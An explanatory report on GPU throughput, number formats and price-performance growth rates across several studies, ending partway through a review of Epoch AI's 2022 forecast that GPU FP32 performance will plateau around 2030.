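# GPU price-performance and whether transistor scaling will limit AI chip throughput around 2030

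## How throughput, price and transistor size are measured

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for games. They became the standard hardware for artificial intelligence because training or running a neural network requires similar work, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). The GPU computing power that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for about two decades, partly because manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, the electrical switches that make up digital circuits. Whether this growth can continue once transistors stop shrinking is disputed, and a widely cited 2022 forecast predicted that GPU performance would level off around 2030. The answer depends heavily on which operations and circuits are counted, and on whether performance is measured per chip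 or per dollar.

### Operations per second

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of work, such as training a model, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip does that work. One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second, and one PFLOP/s is a thousand TFLOP/s.

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, calls the small general-purpose arithmetic units in its GPUs CUDA cores. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe what such a core does in one tick of the chip's clock: it multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. That makes two operations per tick, so

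peak FLOP/s = number of cores × clock cycles per second × 2.

The H100, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2022, has 16,896 cores and a top clock speed of 1.98 billion cycles per second, which gives 67 TFLOP/s.

A chip reaches this peak only if every core is busy on every cycle. Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019) compiled the specifications of 4,031 processors in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, and they say such full use is generally impossible in real applications. Peak throughput is still the usual measure because manufacturers publish it for every chip and it does not depend on the software being run.

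### Number formats and tensor cores

A computer stores a number in a fixed count of bits: one for the sign, some for the exponent (how large the number is), and the rest for the significant digits. The 32-bit format, FP32, has 8 exponent bits and 23 digit bits, enough for about seven decimal digits. FP16 has 5 and 10, enough for about three. FP4 has 2 and 1, so it has only sixteen bit patterns and can express only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, makes this workable by giving each block of sixteen numbers a shared scale factor. Despite its name, TF32 has only 19 bits, with the exponent size of FP32 and the digit bits of FP16. Calculations with fewer bits run faster, take up less chip area and need less memory, and neural networks tolerate the lost precision better than most programs do.

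Throughput also depends on which circuit does the arithmetic. Since 2017, NVIDIA has included tensor cores alongside the ordinary ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the first generation as multiplying two 4×4 matrices of FP16 numbers and adding a third matrix to the result. Each of the 16 entries in the result takes four multiply-and-add steps, so a tensor core completes 64 steps, or 128 operations, per clock cycle, compared with two operations for an ordinary core. Later generations handle larger matrices and more number formats. Tensor cores are faster but less flexible, because they can only multiply matrices.

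NVIDIA's Rubin GPU of 2026 shows how far apart the resulting figures now lie. According to NVIDIA's description of its architecture, it has 336 billion transistors and 896 tensor cores. The company's specification page gives these peaks for one GPU:

| Format | Circuit | Peak per GPU | Multiple of FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | ordinary cores | 33 TFLOP/s | 0.25 |
| FP32 | ordinary cores | 130 TFLOP/s | 1 |
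| TF32 | tensor cores | 2 PFLOP/s | 15 |
| FP16 | tensor cores | 4 PFLOP/s | 31 |
| FP8 | tensor cores | 17.5 PFLOP/s | 135 |
| NVFP4, dense | tensor cores | 35 PFLOP/s | 269 |
| NVFP4, sparse | tensor cores | 50 PFLOP/s | 385 |

The figures in the last row apply only with sparsity, where at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero and the hardware can skip them. The dense figures are safer to compare because they don't depend on this pattern.

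NVIDIA's page lists Rubin's throughput as both 130 TFLOP/s and 50 PFLOP/s, which differ by a factor of 385. The 2022 forecast of a ceiling between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s applies to the FP32 row.

Growth rates depend just as much on how throughput is measured. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to "Huang's law", a claim of very fast GPU progress named after NVIDIA's chief executive, because it compares the FP16 speed of old chips with the FP4 speed of new ones. They estimate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Their own method keeps to one format but counts ordinary and tensor cores together. Some analyses that treat the two separately find annual growth in FP16 throughput 26 to 37 percentage points lower.

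Total Processing Performance (TPP), one way to compare chips across number formats, multiplies operations per second by the bits per number. US export rules use it to decide which chips need a licence. With operations counted in trillions per second, Rubin scores 4,160 at FP32, 64,000 at FP16, and 140,000 at both FP8 and dense NVFP4. Going from 8 bits to 4 therefore doubles throughput, as expected from halving the size of the numbers. Going from 16 bits to 8 multiplies throughput by 4.4, more than the shorter numbers alone can explain. Presumably NVIDIA gave a larger share of the silicon to the formats its AI customers use.

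Throughput per GPU also depends on what counts as one GPU. A die is a single piece of silicon, and lithography machines can print circuits on at most about 800 square millimetres at once, which is called the reticle limit. An H100 has one die close to that size. Rubin has two, joined in one package and sold as one GPU. Each Rubin die delivers 65 TFLOP/s at FP32, slightly less than the H100 did four years earlier.

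Useful throughput can fall below peak when memory doesn't supply data fast enough. Rubin's memory can deliver 19.2 trillion bytes per second, according to the same specification page. To keep its tensor cores fully occupied at dense NVFP4, a program must perform about 1,800 operations on every byte it fetches. Multiplying two large matrices meets that requirement because each number is used in many products. Generating text one word at a time for a few users falls far short of it, so much of the chip sits idle until data arrives.

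### Price-performance and rates of growth

Price-performance is peak throughput divided by purchase price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which draws on figures from the research group Epoch AI, uses peak FP32 throughput and converts prices to 2024 dollars with the US consumer price index. It excludes the costs of electricity, cooling and buildings. Our World in Data chose FP32 so that old and new hardware remain comparable, but the series therefore omits most of the throughput that tensor cores have added.

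Price is less certain than throughput, because datacenter GPUs are often sold several to a board at a negotiated price. For NVIDIA's 2025 B300, Del Sozzo and colleagues had to estimate the price of a single GPU from what they could learn about the multi-GPU version.

Anyone planning to train a model cares more about the total work a dollar buys than about the rate. Lifetime FLOP per dollar is

peak FLOP/s × seconds of use ÷ price.

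For example, an H100 bought for $30,000 and used for five years, or 158 million seconds, offers 2.2 billion FLOP/s per dollar at FP32 and 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar over its life. On its tensor cores, at the dense FP16 rate of 989 TFLOP/s, the lifetime figure is 5.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, or 2.1 × 10^18 if the software achieves 40 percent of peak. These figures exclude electricity. The chip draws up to 700 watts, so five years at full load take about 31,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $2,500 at eight cents each. That is small compared with the purchase price, though cooling and the building add to it.

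Energy efficiency is throughput divided by power, measured in FLOP/s per watt or, equivalently, FLOP per joule. The H100 achieves 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule at dense FP16. The power figure is normally the thermal design power, which is the heat a cooling system must be able to remove. Sun and colleagues treat it as a reasonable estimate of average power draw and note that chips can exceed it for short periods.

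Some authors give growth as a doubling time and others as a percentage per year. If a quantity doubles every T years, it grows each year by a factor of 2^(1/T), and it grows tenfold in 3.32 × T years. A doubling time of two years means 41 percent a year, two and a half years means 32 percent, and three years means 26 percent. Over a decade, those three doubling times multiply the starting value by 32, 16 and 10. Growth of 30 percent a year means doubling every 2.6 years.

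### What smaller transistors used to deliver

Moore's law is the observation, first made by Gordon Moore in 1965, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace, usually given as every 18 to 24 months. By itself, it implies nothing about speed or power. The link to speed came from a second regularity, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM found in 1974 when they worked out what happens if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its operating voltage, by the same factor k.

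When a transistor's dimensions and voltage are divided by k, its area falls by a factor of k², so k² times as many fit on the same silicon. Its capacitance, the charge it must move per volt, falls by a factor of k. It switches in 1/k of the time, so the clock can run k times as fast. The power a transistor uses is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock speed, so it changes by a factor of (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k². With k² times as many transistors each using 1/k² of the power, the chip runs no hotter. For a typical generation, k was about 1.4, so each generation offered twice the transistors at 1.4 times the speed, or 2.8 times the potential throughput, for the same power. As long as a finished wafer did not become much more expensive, each transistor also cost about half as much.

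This arrangement ended when designers could no longer lower voltage in step with transistor size, because a transistor with too low a voltage doesn't switch off fully and leaks current all the time. Gargini (2023), in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, dates the resulting power limit to 2003, when an Intel processor reached the practical maximum of 115 to 130 watts. Transistors kept getting faster, but running a whole processor faster would overheat it. From 2005, manufacturers divided processors into several cores at lower clock speeds, which helps only when a program can split its work into parallel pieces. Graphics and neural networks split almost perfectly, which is a large part of why GPUs kept improving after progress in ordinary processors slowed.

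The break is less clear in the product data. Sun and colleagues found that power per square millimetre stayed between 1.2 and 1.8 watts across most generations up to 2019, roughly as Dennard's rule predicts, and that GPU clock speeds tripled from about 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz. Neither finding is strong evidence that the rule still held. Cooling limits force designers to hold power density down however the transistors scale, and Sun and colleagues credit techniques such as shutting off idle parts of the circuit. GPU clock speeds started far below those of ordinary processors, so they had room to rise.

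The remaining energy benefit is modest. Under Dennard's rule, the energy of one switching event falls by a factor of k³, or about 64 percent, per generation. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecast that Gargini chairs, projected a fall of about 11 percent per generation between 2020 and 2034. The same edition, *More Moore* (2020), projected that processor clocks would rise from 3.1 GHz in 2020 to 3.5 GHz in 2025, then fall to 2.9 GHz in 2034.

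Shrinking transistors no longer raises clock speed, and it saves only a fraction of the energy it once did. Density still improves, though unevenly. The fall in cost is the least certain of the gains. An analysis on the trade site SemiWiki projects that a logic transistor will cost more at the 2 nm generation of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's chips, than at the previous one.

### Node names and physical dimensions

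Manufacturers label each generation of their process, called a node, with a length, such as 5 nm, 3 nm, 2 nm or A14 (14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm). These labels were once measurements. Gargini says the industry's 1994 definition was half the distance from one line to the next in the tightest layer of the chip, and complains that companies have since picked whatever alternative suited them. He calculates that the most advanced chips of 2023 were at about 12 nm by the 1994 definition.

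The dimensions of TSMC's 3 nm family support his claim. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* reports that Rubin uses a member of this family called N3P. N3P builds on N3E, for which WikiChip's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) gives a minimum spacing between metal wires of 23 nm, half of which is 11.5 nm. The gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, is 48 nm.

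Jones (2023), in *IEDM 2022*, divides that pitch into the length of the gate, the insulating spacers beside it, and the width of the metal contact that carries current in and out. The gate is the electrode that turns the transistor on and off, and its length is the closest thing to "the size of a transistor". TSMC does not publish this length, but an essay by the engineer Manish KL (2026) puts it at about 12 nm for N3. The essay is a weak source, but the number is plausible. *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node* (Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues, 2026) cites a research transistor from IBM's alliance with the same gate length. If 12 nm is right, the spacers and contact take up the other 36 nm of the pitch, so shortening the gate alone would not bring the transistors much closer together.

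The nanometre figures in process names keep falling faster than the actual dimensions of the transistors. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* lists a gate pitch of about 48 nm for the 2 nm class and 50 nm for Intel's 18A, a process in that class. TSMC's first 3 nm process had a smaller gate pitch, 45 nm.

Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, is a better guide, but it varies with the standard building blocks that designers use to assemble logic. TSMC's N3E process offers small, dense blocks and larger, faster ones. WikiChip calculates 216 million transistors per square millimetre for the densest and 124 million for a high-performance type. The densest N3E blocks fit about 1.56 times as many transistors into the same area as the densest blocks in TSMC's 5 nm process. However, the cells of SRAM, the fast memory next to the chip's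 arithmetic circuits, are the same size in both processes.

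## How fast performance per dollar has grown

Most measurements put growth in GPU performance per dollar between 26 and 49 percent a year. Over a decade, the lower rate multiplies the performance a dollar buys by 10 and the higher rate by 54. The estimates are based on different chips, circuits, number formats and prices, and matching those choices removes much of the gap.

### The FP32 record up to 2023

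Estimates published before 2022 differed widely. In 2018, the Median Group estimated that FP32 price-performance doubled every 1.5 years, or grew 59 percent a year. In 2019, Bergal estimated a doubling time of 4.4 years, or 17 percent a year. Epoch AI sought a firmer estimate in 2022 from a larger dataset. It combined 223 GPUs from the Median Group's list with 413 from the product data of Sun and colleagues, then removed duplicates and GPUs released before 2006, most of which predate general-purpose computing on GPUs and have no published throughput. That left 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, released between 2006 and 2021.

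Epoch found that FP32 throughput per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. That is growth of 33 percent a year. Epoch estimated the trend by fitting a line to throughput per dollar against release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady growth makes a straight line. Throughput alone doubled slightly faster, every 2.31 years. To check whether missing prices had skewed the sample, Epoch also fitted throughput for 1,848 GPUs, with or without a known price, and found nearly the same trend.

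The growth rate depended on which GPUs were included. For the 26 GPUs in the dataset that had been used to train well-known machine-learning models, price-performance grew 40 percent a year, doubling every 2.07 years. Epoch doubted that this reflected faster technical progress, because AI laboratories had probably been spending more over time and moving from middling GPUs to the best available. The confidence interval for this small group's doubling time, 1.54 to 3.13 years, also includes the doubling time for all GPUs.

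Epoch then took the GPU with the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month, 57 in all, and found a doubling time of 2.95 years, or growth of 26 percent a year. It called these the top GPUs because they were the best value, though they were not necessarily the fastest. The typical GPU can't improve faster than the best-value GPU indefinitely, because it would eventually overtake it, so this slower rate may be the better guide to long-run progress. Epoch settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and considered anything below two or above three implausible.

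Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) examined 47 chips used in notable AI experiments since 2010. FP32 throughput doubled every 2.3 years. For the 33 chips with price-performance data, price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, with a 90 percent interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. Epoch adjusted launch prices for inflation and spread them over two years of use. Google's TPU chips had no launch price because Google only rented them out, so Epoch subtracted an assumed 40 percent profit margin from the rental price.

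FP32 throughput per dollar can mislead a buyer of AI hardware. In the same study, the best chip by that measure was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX. But NVIDIA's RTX 4090 performed about ten times as many operations per dollar on 4-bit integers, because it had tensor cores for them. Across the chips in the study, running FP16 on tensor cores was on average about eight times as fast as running FP32 on the same chip. That is three doublings, so a developer who switched formats gained the equivalent of seven years of FP32 growth.

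### Counting tensor cores

A one-time gain of that size can dominate a growth rate. NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 had no tensor cores and reached about 21 TFLOP/s at FP16. In Epoch AI's chip-by-chip data, the H100 of 2022 reaches 130 TFLOP/s at FP16 on its ordinary cores and 990 on its tensor cores. Over the six and a half years between the two chips, FP16 throughput grew by 33 percent a year if the H100 is measured on its ordinary cores, and by 82 percent a year if it is measured on its tensor cores.

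Epoch counts the gain from tensor cores separately and finds that FP16 throughput without them has grown 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. But for NVIDIA's B200 and several AMD chips, Epoch's data list the same FP16 throughput with and without tensor cores, so the 36 percent figure probably includes some tensor-core throughput.

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT combine ordinary and tensor cores in a single trend. For each of 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, they use the throughput of whichever core type is fastest at a given precision. They reason that the two types compete for the same area of silicon, so NVIDIA can shrink one to enlarge the other. In the B300, for instance, it cut back the FP64 cores. By this measure, FP16 throughput grew 62.3 percent a year, doubling every 1.43 years, and FP32 throughput grew 51.4 percent a year, doubling every 1.67 years.

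Launch prices rose 14.8 percent a year, doubling every 5.03 years, so throughput per dollar grew more slowly than throughput. It grew 40.8 percent a year at FP16 and 31.3 percent at FP32. These rates are for dense arithmetic. Sparsity adds 8 or 9 percentage points where a program can use it.

Power rose 4.6 percent a year, more slowly than price, so throughput per watt grew faster than throughput per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that throughput per watt grew about 6 to 8 percentage points a year more slowly than throughput itself, at roughly 55 percent a year for FP16 and 45 percent for FP32.

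They also tracked the fastest NVIDIA GPU of each year. Its FP16 throughput grew 68.7 percent a year, faster than that of the whole range, but its price grew 22.7 percent a year, and its throughput per dollar grew two to three percentage points more slowly than the range's.

The MIT rates fairly describe what NVIDIA's customers could buy, but they are less suitable for projection. The introduction of tensor cores for FP16 in 2017 and for 32-bit work in 2020 each gave a one-time jump, which a fitted line spreads over eighteen years as if it were part of the normal pace. Growth is slower when tensor cores are compared only with tensor cores. In Epoch's data, throughput rose 45 percent a year, from about 120 TFLOP/s for the V100 in 2017 to 2,500 for the Blackwell Ultra in 2025, and part of that came from putting two dies in a package. Packaging affects the per-dollar rates less, since a second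 die adds cost as well as throughput.

The prices are the weakest part of the dataset. NVIDIA seldom announces an official price for its best datacenter GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues found prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs, and time explains only about half of the variation in those. They also did not adjust the prices for inflation. US consumer prices rose by roughly 2.5 percent a year over the period, so the growth rates would be about three percentage points higher in constant dollars.

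### Growth rates that mix precisions

Huang's law, which mixes number formats, gives a much higher rate. In the version that NVIDIA presented in 2024, AI performance rose a thousandfold in eight years, from 19 TFLOP/s in FP16 on the P100 to 20,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity on a Blackwell GPU, or 138 percent a year. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four, and sparsity for another factor of two. The remaining growth is about 130-fold, or 84 percent a year, which still includes the gain from the introduction of tensor cores.

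Del Sozzo and colleagues consider the mixture questionable for describing past growth and plainly wrong for predicting future growth, because the number of bits cannot keep falling. Halving 4 bits twice leaves only one. They do not expect their own rates to last either, since reduced precision and multi-die GPUs may soon bring diminishing returns.

Their objection applies in a small way to their own data. NVIDIA's GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP32 speeds for the early part of the FP16 trend. They justify this by saying that those chips had to emulate 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit circuits. From 2020, their FP32 trend switches to the 19-bit TF32 format. For the A100, released that year, the switch raises the "FP32" figure from about 20 TFLOP/s to 160.

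According to Epoch AI's overview *What you need to know about AI chips*, last updated in November 2026, the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 did six years earlier, at six times the price. That would require about a hundredfold gain in throughput, but the gain at FP16 was only about fiftyfold, or eight to nine times per dollar. The figure of 17 matches the H100's speed at 8 bits, so about half of the improvement comes from halving the precision. The overview's general estimate is that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which would give a much smaller gain of 5.3 times over six years.

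### What buyers got for their money

All these studies treat each GPU model as one data point, whether NVIDIA sold a few thousand units or a few million. In August 2026, Epoch AI published a series that weights chips by sales. It covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, sold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. For each quarter Q, Epoch calculates

performance per dollar (Q) = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ),

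where unitsᵢ is the number of chips of type i sold in that quarter and TPP is Total Processing Performance. The top of the fraction is all the computing power sold in the quarter, and the bottom is all the money spent on it, in constant 2025 dollars. The result is an average of each chip's performance per dollar, weighted by its share of spending.

In the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, buyers spent about $60 billion on these chips. More than half went to NVIDIA's GB300, which offered 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. Another quarter of the spending went to the GB200, which offered 1.76 times. Google's TPU v6e offered 5.88 times, partly because Epoch uses what Google paid its manufacturing partners rather than a market price, but it made up less than 3 percent of spending and so had little effect on the average. That average was 2.3 times the H100 level,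 up from 0.9 times in the first quarter of 2023.

A line fitted through the twelve quarters shows performance per dollar growing 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45 percent. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to the H100 and the closely related H200. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation. Two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 20 percent of spending at the end of 2024 and 79 percent a year later.

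Price cuts on existing chips contributed very little of the growth. In Epoch's data, the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, this raised its performance per dollar by about 8 percent a year. Epoch holds the price of every other chip constant, so its data omit any later discounts on those chips.

TPP only partly corrects for precision, because a chip can have a higher TPP at one format than at another. Epoch lists the GB300 as having roughly 200 times the performance of the P100. The ratio is only 120 to 130 at FP16, so Epoch appears to have rated the GB300 at FP4, where NVIDIA gave it extra throughput and its TPP is about 1.5 times as high as at FP16. Using the GB300's FP16 rating in the quarterly averages lowers the trend from 49 to about 40 percent a year. That is close to the MIT rate for FP16, even though the two studies differ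 in period, chips and weighting.

Three years is also a short period in an industry that releases a new generation about every two years. The series contains one complete changeover, from the H100's generation to Blackwell, and the growth rate depends on how much of that changeover falls inside the window. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives 40 percent a year. The fitted line is steeper because most of the rise came in one burst between two flatter stretches.

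Performance per dollar has improved much more with some new GPU generations than with others. In early 2023, at the prices Epoch uses, NVIDIA's H100 offered only 27 percent more performance per dollar than the A100, released about two years earlier. The H100 had three times the FP16 throughput, but it also cost far more. Measured over that transition alone, performance per dollar grew about 11 percent a year. In late 2024, the GB200 offered about 90 percent more performance per dollar than the H100.

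The 90 percent interval does not capture this uncertainty. Epoch obtained it by resampling the twelve quarters, so it reflects scatter within the period but not the chance that the next generation brings a small gain. The series does show that buyers got 91 percent more computing power per dollar in 2025 than in 2024, by Epoch's count, and that no plateau had begun by then. It is too short to show that long-run growth has accelerated from 30 or 40 percent to 49 percent, and it cannot separate the contribution of smaller transistors from those of design, precision and pricing.

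### Why the rates differ

The table shows all the main results converted to growth per year. Ranges in brackets are 95 percent intervals for the 2022 study and 90 percent intervals for the others.

| Study | Chips | Format and circuits | Throughput | Throughput per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32, ordinary cores | 35% | 33% (29–36) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | FP32, ordinary cores | 41% | 40% (25–57) |
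| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 best-value GPUs | FP32, ordinary cores | – | 26% (22–31) |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 47 AI chips, 2010–2023 | FP32, ordinary cores | 35% | 39% (27–54) |
| Epoch AI, data to 2025 | AI chips | FP16, tensor cores mostly separate | 36% | – |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16, tensor cores included | 62% | 41% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | the same | FP32, tensor cores included | 51% | 31% |
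| Epoch AI, August 2026 | 24 AI chips sold 2023–2025, weighted by spending | TPP | – | 49% (36–66) |

The throughput column varies more than the per-dollar column. NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs gained speed much faster than GPUs in general, but their prices also rose faster, so the gains per dollar were similar. At FP32, Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT list Epoch's growth rates as 28 percent for throughput and 30 percent for throughput per dollar, and their own as 51 and 31 percent. The closeness of the per-dollar rates is partly a coincidence, since the MIT figure includes tensor cores and leaves out inflation.

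They make a similar comparison with *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), in which Baily and colleagues used a broad database of NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, including those for laptops and desktops, and left out tensor cores. The paper found that throughput grew 23 percent a year while prices fell 1 percent, which implies that throughput per dollar grew about 24 percent a year, less than every figure in the table. A low rate is expected because the sample includes many cheap graphics cards and the measurements exclude tensor cores, the circuits that NVIDIA improved most.

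Sources also define "price" differently. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman 2024), published by Epoch AI, reports the same 30 percent rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues compare with their own. When Epoch AI compares leading datacenter hardware, it divides the price of a complete eight-GPU NVIDIA server by eight, so the cost per GPU includes a share of the server and its networking. It then adjusts for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry. Our World in Data adjusts with consumer prices because no index of AI-specific prices exists and consumer prices at least show what else the money could have bought.

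Another limitation of launch prices is that they date each improvement to a chip's release, although buyers benefit later. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), economists writing for the US Federal Reserve, follow this convention in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, which plots the cost of a TFLOP/s by the release date of leading GPUs and describes the decline as precipitous. NVIDIA released the H100 in 2022, yet the H100 and H200 still accounted for about 64 percent of the spending that Epoch tracked in 2024. A series based on sales would show what people bought.

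This is why Epoch AI could publish two different rates in November 2026 without contradicting itself. *Trends in AI* still gave growth of 49 percent a year since 2023, while its overview of AI chips gave 32 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years, across chip generations since the early 2010s.

The 49 percent figure is the measure to use for growth in the computing power the AI industry got per dollar from 2023 to 2025. The MIT study's 41 percent, or about 44 percent after inflation, is the best figure for growth in the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs on AI work at a fixed 16-bit precision. The 62 percent rate describes the speed of a single GPU and is too high to use in any budget because it ignores the rise in price.

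The growth rates for FP32 on ordinary cores, 26 to 40 percent a year, are the most useful for judging what smaller transistors have contributed. They exclude the gains from tensor cores and lower-precision number formats, although they still include the effects of changes in design, clock speed and price. The forecast ceiling applies to the same cores, so their performance growth could slow while the figures that AI companies care about keep growing rapidly for some years.

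## The case for a plateau between 2027 and 2035

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, forecasts that the FP32 throughput of the best GPUs will reach a ceiling between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. That is 1.5 to 15 times the H100's 67 TFLOP/s. In their model, GPUs got faster because newer chips had smaller transistors and more cores. Both trends have limits, because transistors can't become smaller than a few atoms and a useful core needs a minimum number of transistors. Once chips reach both limits, throughput in the model stops rising.

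The forecast covers only the ordinary cores of GPUs made from field-effect transistors, the kind in all present chips. Even for these cores, improvement is expected to become "significantly harder" around the mid-2030s, according to the model's summary, which is a weaker claim than that it will stop.

### From cores and process size to throughput

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They began with 21 features that might predict throughput, then dropped those that correlated weakly with it, changed too irregularly over the years or had no causal effect on it. Six remained: the number of cores, the process size (the nanometre figure in the name of the manufacturing process), the clock speed and three properties of the memory. They kept the first two, partly because a standard test that penalises extra variables favoured that pair. The fitted equation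 is

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nm).

Because every term is logarithmic, the coefficients act as exponents. Doubling the number of cores multiplies throughput by 2^0.919, or 1.89, and halving the process size multiplies it by 2^0.397, or 1.32.

The H100 is a fair test, since it came out after the data end. It has 16,896 cores, and NVIDIA calls its process 4N, so the process size is 4 nm. The logarithms are 4.228 and 0.602, which gives

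10.07 + 3.88 − 0.24 = 13.71,

or 52 TFLOP/s. The specification is 67, so the equation comes out 23 percent too low. (4N belongs to TSMC's 5 nm family, and entering 5 nm instead lowers the estimate to 47.) For the older A100, with 6,912 cores at 7 nm, the equation gives 18 TFLOP/s against a specified 19.5.

The errors arise because peak throughput also depends on clock speed, which the equation doesn't include and in effect estimates from the other two numbers. For the H100, it implies a clock speed of 1.52 GHz, but the real figure is 1.98 GHz. Process size in the equation is mainly a stand-in for clock speed, which rose as process sizes shrank.

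The equation accounts for 95.0 percent of the variation in throughput, but the number of cores alone accounts for 93.6 percent. This is expected, because manufacturers calculate throughput by multiplying by the number of cores, and it makes the good fit less impressive than it looks. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also warn against interpreting the coefficients as causal effects, because GPUs with more cores tend to have smaller transistors.

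In the fitted trends, the number of cores grew 29 percent a year, doubling every 2.70 years, and process size fell 14 percent a year, halving every 4.76 years. According to the performance equation, core growth raises throughput by 27 percent a year and shrinking process size raises it by 6 percent a year, for a combined 34 percent. On a logarithmic scale, core count accounts for about four fifths of that growth.

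Most of the extra cores depended on shrinking transistors. The number of transistors per GPU doubled every 2.68 years, almost exactly as fast as the number of cores. A typical core therefore took about as many transistors in 2021 as in 2006, and designers added cores because they had more transistors. Some of those transistors came from larger dies, and the rest from shrinking.

### Two limits and two kinks

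The model extends both trends until each reaches a limit. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu were unsure exactly where the limits lie, so they gave each a probability distribution. For process size, the distribution has a median of 1.5 nm, with 90 percent of the probability between 0.9 and 2.8 nm and almost none below 0.7 nm.

The second limit is the smallest number of transistors that can make a good core. GPUs in the dataset ranged from 600,000 to 40 million transistors per core, and those used for large machine-learning experiments had at least about 2.5 million. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed that AI chips could go below that figure but probably not far below the historical minimum. Their distribution for this limit has a median of 1.35 million, with 90 percent of the probability between about 0.6 and 3.1 million.

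The model represents the best GPUs by using time trends fitted to the leading edge of the data instead of the middle. The trend for process size uses the 5th percentile, since smaller is better. The trend for the number of cores uses the 80th, 85th, 90th or 95th percentile. These four have different slopes, and there was no strong reason to prefer one, so each run picks one at random. The model was run 1,000 times, and each run also draws a size limit and a core limit.

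Every run produces a curve with two kinks. At the first, transistors stop shrinking, but throughput keeps rising for a while because designers can still divide the same number of transistors into more and simpler cores. At the second, cores can't get any simpler, and throughput stops rising. The median dates for the kinks are 2030 and 2033. If core counts kept growing at the average historical rate over those three years, they would roughly double, and each core would have about half as many transistors.

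The H100 illustrates how much the second step contributes. The chip has about 80 billion transistors, or 4.7 million per core. At 1.35 million per core, the same transistors would make 59,000 cores, and the equation gives 160 TFLOP/s without shrinking the transistors, which is already within the predicted range for the ceiling. This figure is optimistic, because a real chip needs many of those transistors for memory, tensor cores and wiring control.

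The width of the range comes mostly from the number of cores. At a process size of 1.5 nm, the equation gives 10^14 FLOP/s with about 23,000 cores, only a third more than the H100 has, and 10^15 with about 280,000. Process size has little direct effect. Going from 4 nm to 0.7 nm would only double the throughput of a chip with a fixed number of cores.

The choice of limit has a larger effect on the dates. At the average historical pace, process size takes ten years to fall from 3 nm to 0.7 nm, so this choice alone can move the first kink by a decade. The pace is also uncertain. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assume that shrinking continues as it did over the previous 15 years, but they acknowledge that rising research costs could slow it. Industry forecasts of when the main dimensions will stop shrinking have also moved, from around 2024 in the IRDS (2016) to 2028 in its 2020 edition.

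Running the model for the median GPU instead of the best ones moves the kinks to 2034 and 2039 and raises the ceiling to between 3 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, three to five times higher than before. Both versions use the same limits on transistors and cores, so the ceilings should match. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu call the result counterintuitive and attribute it to faster growth in the median GPU's throughput, which doubled every 2.34 years, compared with every 2.69 years for the best GPUs. They think the best GPUs had become harder to improve while ordinary ones were still catching up. They trust the version for the best GPUs more and regard the other as an overestimate.

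That preference is reasonable, since an ordinary GPU shouldn't end up faster than the best one. But because of the mismatch, the predicted ceiling depends partly on how steeply the authors drew the trend lines, and not only on physical limits.

### How small a transistor can get

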